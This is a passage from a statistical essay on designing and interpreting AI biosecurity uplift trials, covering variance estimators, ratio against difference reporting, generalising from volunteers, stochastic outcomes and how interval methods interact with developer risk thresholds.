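The control group contributes 86% of the estimated variance of the Opus 4 log ratio because its average score is so low. Both ratios use the same control group, so if its members happened to be unusually weak, both ratios are too high. Adding people to the control group would therefore make both ratios more precise, and would help more than adding the same number to either model group.

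### When few people succeed without the model

A ratio becomes unstable when hardly anyone in the control arm succeeds. The table shows invented trials in which 10 of 50 people succeed with the model. The intervals use Neyman's formula for the difference and the log-ratio formula for the ratio.

| Successes without the model | Ratio | 95% interval | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
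| 5 of 50 | 2 | 0.7 to 5.5 | 10 points | −4 to 24 |
| 2 of 50 | 5 | 1.1 to 22 | 16 points | 4 to 28 |
| 1 of 50 | 10 | 1.3 to 77 | 18 points | 6 to 30 |
| 0 of 50 | undefined | none | 20 points | 9 to 31 |

If one of the two successful control participants had failed, the ratio would have doubled from 5 to 10, but the difference would have risen by only 2 percentage points. With one success in the control arm, Fieller's method gives no upper limit for the ratio, because the data are consistent with a true control rate very close to zero.

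When the control arm has no successes, researchers sometimes add half a success and half a failure to each arm so that they can calculate a ratio. In the last trial in the table, this gives a ratio of 21 with an interval from 1.3 to 350. Adding a tenth instead of a half gives a ratio of 101, so the result depends mostly on the number the researchers chose to add.

Tasks that almost nobody completes unaided are often the best for detecting uplift, but they are also where a ratio is least reliable. Researchers who report a ratio should also report the difference. Unless the ratio is exactly 1, readers can then work out both success rates, because the control rate is the difference divided by the ratio minus 1. A ratio of 2 means a rise from 1% to 2% if the difference is 1 percentage point, and from 40% to 80% if it is 40 points. Publishing the number of successes and the size of each arm is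 better still, because readers can then calculate the intervals themselves.

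## Does the result extend to other people, or to a repeat of the trial?

Neyman's argument covers the people in a trial on the one occasion they took part. Governments and developers usually want to know about other people, and researchers may want to know what would happen if the same people repeated the trial. Both questions involve random variation that Neyman left out, which changes how much his estimator overstates the variance.

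### Participants drawn at random

Suppose researchers draw N participants at random from a very large population, such as all the undergraduates in a country, and then randomly assign them to the arms. The estimated uplift can now miss the population's average uplift because of who happens to be in the sample, as well as because of who gets the model. Ding, Li and Miratrix (2017), in *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference*, add up the two contributions:

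1. The participants' own average uplift varies from one sample to another with variance Vτ/N, where Vτ is the effect variance in the whole population.
2. Within any one sample, random assignment adds Neyman's variance, S₁²/N₁ + S₀²/N₀ − Sτ²/N. Over all possible samples this averages V₁/N₁ + V₀/N₀ − Vτ/N, where V₁ and V₀ are the population's variances of outcomes with and without the model.
3. In the sum, the two Vτ/N terms cancel and leave V₁/N₁ + V₀/N₀.

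The expected value of Neyman's estimator equals this amount, so the estimator is unbiased for the population. The table shows the cancellation for trials with 20 people per arm. In each population, 75% of people would succeed with the model and 25% without it.

| Share the model helps | Share it harms | Variance from assignment | Variance from sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.0125 | 0.0063 | 0.0188 |
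| 60% | 10% | 0.0075 | 0.0113 | 0.0188 |
| 75% | 25% | 0 | 0.0188 | 0.0188 |

When more people's results depend on the model, random assignment contributes less to the variance and the choice of participants contributes more, by the same amount. Ding and Dasgupta's correction subtracts about 0.006 here, which is right for the participants in the first row but would make the variance estimate for the population about a third too small.

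Some of the reduction still applies if the population is small. Aronow and colleagues derived their sharp bounds for a random sample from a population of any size. The amount to subtract is the effect variance divided by the size of the population, not the size of the trial. For 150 employees drawn at random from a company of 1,500, that is a tenth of the amount for the 150 alone. With an infinite population, their estimator becomes the ordinary one.

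### Volunteers

Uplift trials rarely select their participants at random from a larger population. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed mostly used convenience samples, recruited through partner organisations, through social media or by contacting people directly.

Greenland (1990), in *Randomization, Statistics, and Causal Inference*, tried to define a population that such volunteers do represent, using the Framingham study, which followed residents of a Massachusetts town to learn what causes heart disease. Framingham's white men could not represent all white American men, because rates of heart disease differ between people of different European ancestry and the mix of ancestries varies by region. Narrowing the population to eastern Massachusetts did not help much, since the town had few Greek immigrants or members of the old English families. Greenland concluded that any defensible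 population would look artificial and might not be much larger than Framingham itself. In addition, about a third of the people invited declined or dropped out, and not at random.

The same exercise for Active Site gives something like "English-speaking adults near Boston with almost no laboratory experience, a free summer in 2025 and an interest in this sort of work", a group that few risk assessments are about.

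The mismatch matters if the model helps some groups more than others. Half of Active Site's participants came from biological sciences. Suppose that models add 5 percentage points for such people and 20 for everyone else. A trial with half of each would estimate an uplift of 12.5 points, but in a population where one person in ten has a biological background, the average would be 18.5. Enlarging the trial with the same mix would narrow the interval around 12.5 until it excluded 18.5.

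Researchers can reweight the results if they know how the population differs and have measured the relevant traits. They can't do this for malicious intent. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can't recruit the attackers many of these studies are about, so they use students or professionals, whose motives, incentives and constraints are different. An attacker might work for years instead of eight weeks, or already have relevant training. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had graduate degrees in science.

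Random sampling from today's population wouldn't ensure that the result holds in later years, because people change. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that a complete beginner with generative AI might show little uplift, but could succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that studies measure how well people use models now, while a release decision depends on how well they will use them over the next few years.

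### Should researchers claim anything about a wider population?

Greenland would describe the people in the study. He doubted that imprecise information about an ill-defined population is worth more than precise information about the participants. He was writing mainly about studies without random assignment, but his objection to imaginary sampling also applies to trials. Random assignment justifies a statement about the participants without any assumption about where they came from. Ding and colleagues likewise call the assumption of random sampling from an infinite population "typically untenable".

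The argument for generalising is that people commission uplift trials to learn about more than the 153 participants. If researchers say nothing about anyone else, readers will extrapolate anyway, probably with less care. A statistical model of a wider population at least makes the assumptions visible. It also lets researchers examine how much the answer would vary with new people and new tasks, as Hong and colleagues did with their estimate for a "typical" task. UC Davis' *Chapter 10*, course notes on random variability, calls the imagined population a "useful fiction".

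The plain Neyman interval is calculated the same way whether the result is meant to apply to the participants or to a larger population. Ding and colleagues show that a variance formula derived by assuming an infinite population is also valid for the participants, though it may be too large, even if no sampling took place. Researchers can therefore report one interval that is conservative for the participants and would be about right for a population if the participants were a random sample of it. Researchers who subtract a sharp bound from the variance estimate can no longer make the claim about the population.

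In most trials, the bound narrows the interval too little to justify that. But neither statement covers the difference between volunteers and attackers, which may well be larger than the margin of error. Researchers have to argue about that difference separately.

### When success depends on luck

Maya's two potential outcomes have so far been fixed. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so she could ask the same question twice and get good advice only once. Laboratory work can also fail by bad luck, even when done properly. It may be more realistic to say that Maya has a 75% chance of success with the model and a 25% chance without it.

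De Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, trace the idea to work in epidemiology in the 1980s, and note that the statistician Philip Dawid criticised fixed potential outcomes as a form of "fatalism". *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) describes recent theories of causation that no longer require a question about what would have happened to have a single answer.

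In a 2021 debate on a statistics blog, *a counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference*, a contributor named Vickers gives an example in which everyone tosses two coins and anyone who throws a head is executed. The treatment removes one coin, which lowers each person's chance of death from 75% to 50%. If we treat outcomes as fixed, we have to divide people into those the treatment saves and those it doesn't affect, even though it raised everyone's chance of survival by the same 25 percentage points.

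De Paula and Tamer define the average effect in this setting as the average difference between people's expected outcomes with and without treatment. For a pass-or-fail task, participant i has probability qᵢ(1) of succeeding with the model and qᵢ(0) without it. The expected individual effect is dᵢ = qᵢ(1) − qᵢ(0), and the expected uplift is the mean of dᵢ over the participants. It is the average we would get if the same people could repeat the trial many times, with chance acting independently each time and no memory of earlier attempts.

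### Why Neyman's estimator stays conservative

Neyman's estimator works for the expected uplift too, provided that one person's luck is unrelated to another's and to the assignment. The derivation splits the variance into a part due to assignment and a part due to luck:

1. If every participant's score were simply their chance of success, Neyman's formula would apply to those scores. It gives S²(q₁)/N₁ + S²(q₀)/N₀ − S²(d)/N, where S² is the variance across participants of the quantity in brackets.
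2. Actual results differ from the chances by luck. Someone with chance q has a result with variance q(1 − q). Write L₁ for the average of this quantity over all participants with the model and L₀ for the average without it. Because people's luck is independent, luck adds L₁/N₁ + L₀/N₀ to the variance of the estimated uplift.
3. The sample variance in the model arm picks up both the differences between people's chances and their luck, so it averages S²(q₁) + L₁. In the other arm it averages S²(q₀) + L₀.
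4. Neyman's estimator therefore averages [S²(q₁) + L₁]/N₁ + [S²(q₀) + L₀]/N₀. This exceeds the true variance by S²(d)/N.

The excess has the same form as before, with expected individual effects in place of fixed ones. In *Clustering and External Validity in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Deeb and de Chaisemartin (2019) prove the result for outcomes of any kind and allow luck to matter more for some people than for others. The estimator is exactly right on average when the model improves everyone's chances by the same amount. Such equal effects are quite possible when each person has a chance of passing, though they could hardly ever occur if pass-or-fail outcomes were fixed.

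### When the correction removes too much

If whether each person would pass with or without assistance is fixed, an average uplift of 50 points means that individual effects must differ, because each person's effect can only be −100, 0 or 100 points. But if each person only has some chance of passing, everyone's chance can rise by the same 50 points. Ding and Dasgupta's correction may then subtract an excess from Neyman's variance estimate that doesn't exist.

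In a trial with 20 people per arm where everyone's chance of success rises from 25% to 75%, the true variance of the estimated uplift is 0.1875/20 + 0.1875/20 = 0.0188. Neyman's estimator averages exactly that, while the corrected one averages 0.0128, about a third too low. For the most likely result, 15 successes against 5, the two estimates are 0.020 and 0.013, the figures Ding and Dasgupta give for those counts. Over repeated trials, Neyman's 95% interval would contain the expected uplift about 94% of the time, and the corrected interval about 88%.

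The correction subtracts too much even when the model helps some people moderately more than others. If the model raised half the participants' chances by 30 percentage points and the other half's by 70, one could safely subtract only about a sixth of what the formula does.

The correction is riskiest on tasks that nobody completes unaided, which is also where it looked most useful. When 10 of 50 people succeed with the model and none of 50 without it, the correction lowers the standard error from 5.7 to 4.1 percentage points. The lower figure is justified if a fixed fifth of the participants would succeed with the model. If instead each participant has a 20% chance of succeeding with the model, the expected effect is the same for everyone and 5.7 is the right figure.

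A single result per person can't distinguish these cases. De Paula and Tamer make a similar point about one-off data on people's choices, and show that repeated observations can help if each person's probabilities stay the same. That assumption is doubtful in an uplift trial, because people learn from their first attempt.

The correction is still valid for the average uplift in that particular run if we imagine that luck had fixed both of Maya's outcomes before the trial began. But this average includes the luck she would have had in the arm she never entered, which makes it an odd quantity to estimate. Yang (2025), in *Design-Based Inference under Random Potential Outcomes*, argues that researchers usually care about the process that produces the outcomes rather than one realisation of it.

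The choice has little practical effect for Active Site. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, so one unlucky failure didn't have to decide their result, though some luck surely remained. The correction moved the ends of the trial's intervals by about a point at most, so there is little reason to risk an invalid interval for that gain.

### Would a repeat give the same result?

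The expected uplift applies to a repeat of the trial under the same conditions, with only individual luck changing. A real repeat would also have different rooms, supervisors and supplies. Yang notes that researchers cannot learn anything about luck that everybody shares by recruiting more people.

Deeb and de Chaisemartin show how much this can matter by reanalysing an experiment on rainfall insurance in 37 Indian villages. A visit from an insurance educator raised the share of households buying insurance by an estimated 11.5 percentage points. The standard error was 4.3 points taking the conditions during the experiment as given, but 8.9 points after allowing for events that might have affected whole villages differently. They could therefore conclude that the visits had worked on that occasion, but not that further visits would work.

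Even the larger standard error covers only the kinds of event that varied between those villages. Active Site ran its trial at one site during one summer, so it has no comparable groups and can't estimate this uncertainty. We would learn much more about it from a second trial elsewhere than from extra participants in the same building.

### What "conservative" means for a decision

Neyman's estimator is conservative about error rates, not in the everyday sense of tending to overstate a danger. Its wider intervals make it harder both to show uplift and to rule it out.

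Whether that protects anyone depends on who has to prove what. The table applies two possible rules to results from the trials at Active Site and Los Alamos. The 15-point limit is invented. Like the earlier calculation, the second row assumes that the models would have helped 28 participants and harmed 7.

| Result | 95% interval, in points | Require safeguards unless the trial rules out 15 points | Require safeguards only if the trial shows uplift |
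|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture, Neyman | −1.8 to 28.9 | Yes | No |
| Cell culture, allowing for the effect variance | 0.1 to 27.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Core sequence, Neyman | −8.9 to 6.1 | No | No |
| Los Alamos, first attempt, exact | −20 to 70 | Yes | No |

Under the rule that requires proof of uplift, Neyman's wider interval for cell culture removes the requirement for safeguards. The developer would also have little reason to pay for a large trial, since a trial of ten people will almost never show uplift. The opposite rule gives the developer a reason to run a larger, more precise trial. If half of people complete a task and the model has no effect, a trial with about 85 people per arm has an even chance of ruling out a 15-point gain. An even chance of ruling out a 5-point gain takes about 770 per arm.

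Neyman's interval is not conservative for the average effect in a wider population. If the participants were a random sample of that population, the interval would miss the population's average effect about 5% of the time, the usual error rate. The interval doesn't account for differences between volunteers and the wider population.

### Developer thresholds

Developers often state their thresholds in words, so it is hard to say what an interval would have to exclude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in the risk report it published that August. A model used to reach the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, but now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors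 significant uplift but do not reach the new threshold.

A trial that compares a model with the internet is relevant to the old wording, although someone would still have to decide how many points count as significant. It can't settle whether the new wording applies, because uplift doesn't prove that a model can replace an expert, and a lack of uplift among novices is little evidence of what a trained person could do with the model.

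A more direct test would give one arm a model and the other the help of a human expert. Neyman's formula also applies to that comparison. Suppose that 40 of 50 people succeed with the expert and 30 of 50 with the model. The expert's advantage is 20 points, with an interval from 2 to 38. If "substitute" meant coming within 10 points of the expert, this trial could not rule out that the model is a substitute, even though people did significantly better with the expert. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would need a larger trial or have to treat the uncertainty as a reason for safeguards.

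### What the Active Site limits support

In its 2025 planning trials, Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and expected significant additional risk at 5. Those limits were for scores on written plans, so applying them to laboratory success is only an illustration. For Active Site's core sequence, the upper end of the interval for the ratio is 2.62, 2.85 or 5.8, depending on the method. The choice of method, which few readers of a risk report would notice, would therefore determine whether the result passes the lower limit, narrowly fails it or fails both.

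The upper limit for the difference changes less with the method, from 6.1 points with Neyman's formula to 6.9 in the published analysis. But it applies only to the average uplift for these participants, using the models of that summer. Paskov and colleagues warn that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects.

The trial also gives an upper limit on the share of people helped, meaning those who would fail without the models but succeed with them. If outcomes are fixed, this share can't exceed the success rate with the models. The observed rate was 4 in 77, or 5.2%, and its 95% Wilson interval extends to about 13%. Someone worried about misuse might reasonably care more about that 13% than about the 6.9-point limit on the average effect.

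Neither figure is an upper limit for a determined attacker. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable for estimating "worst-case frontier risk", or what people could do with better tools built around the models. But success in the trial was also easier than the real undertaking would be, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some of the tasks. A variance formula can't be used to determine which of these differences matters more.
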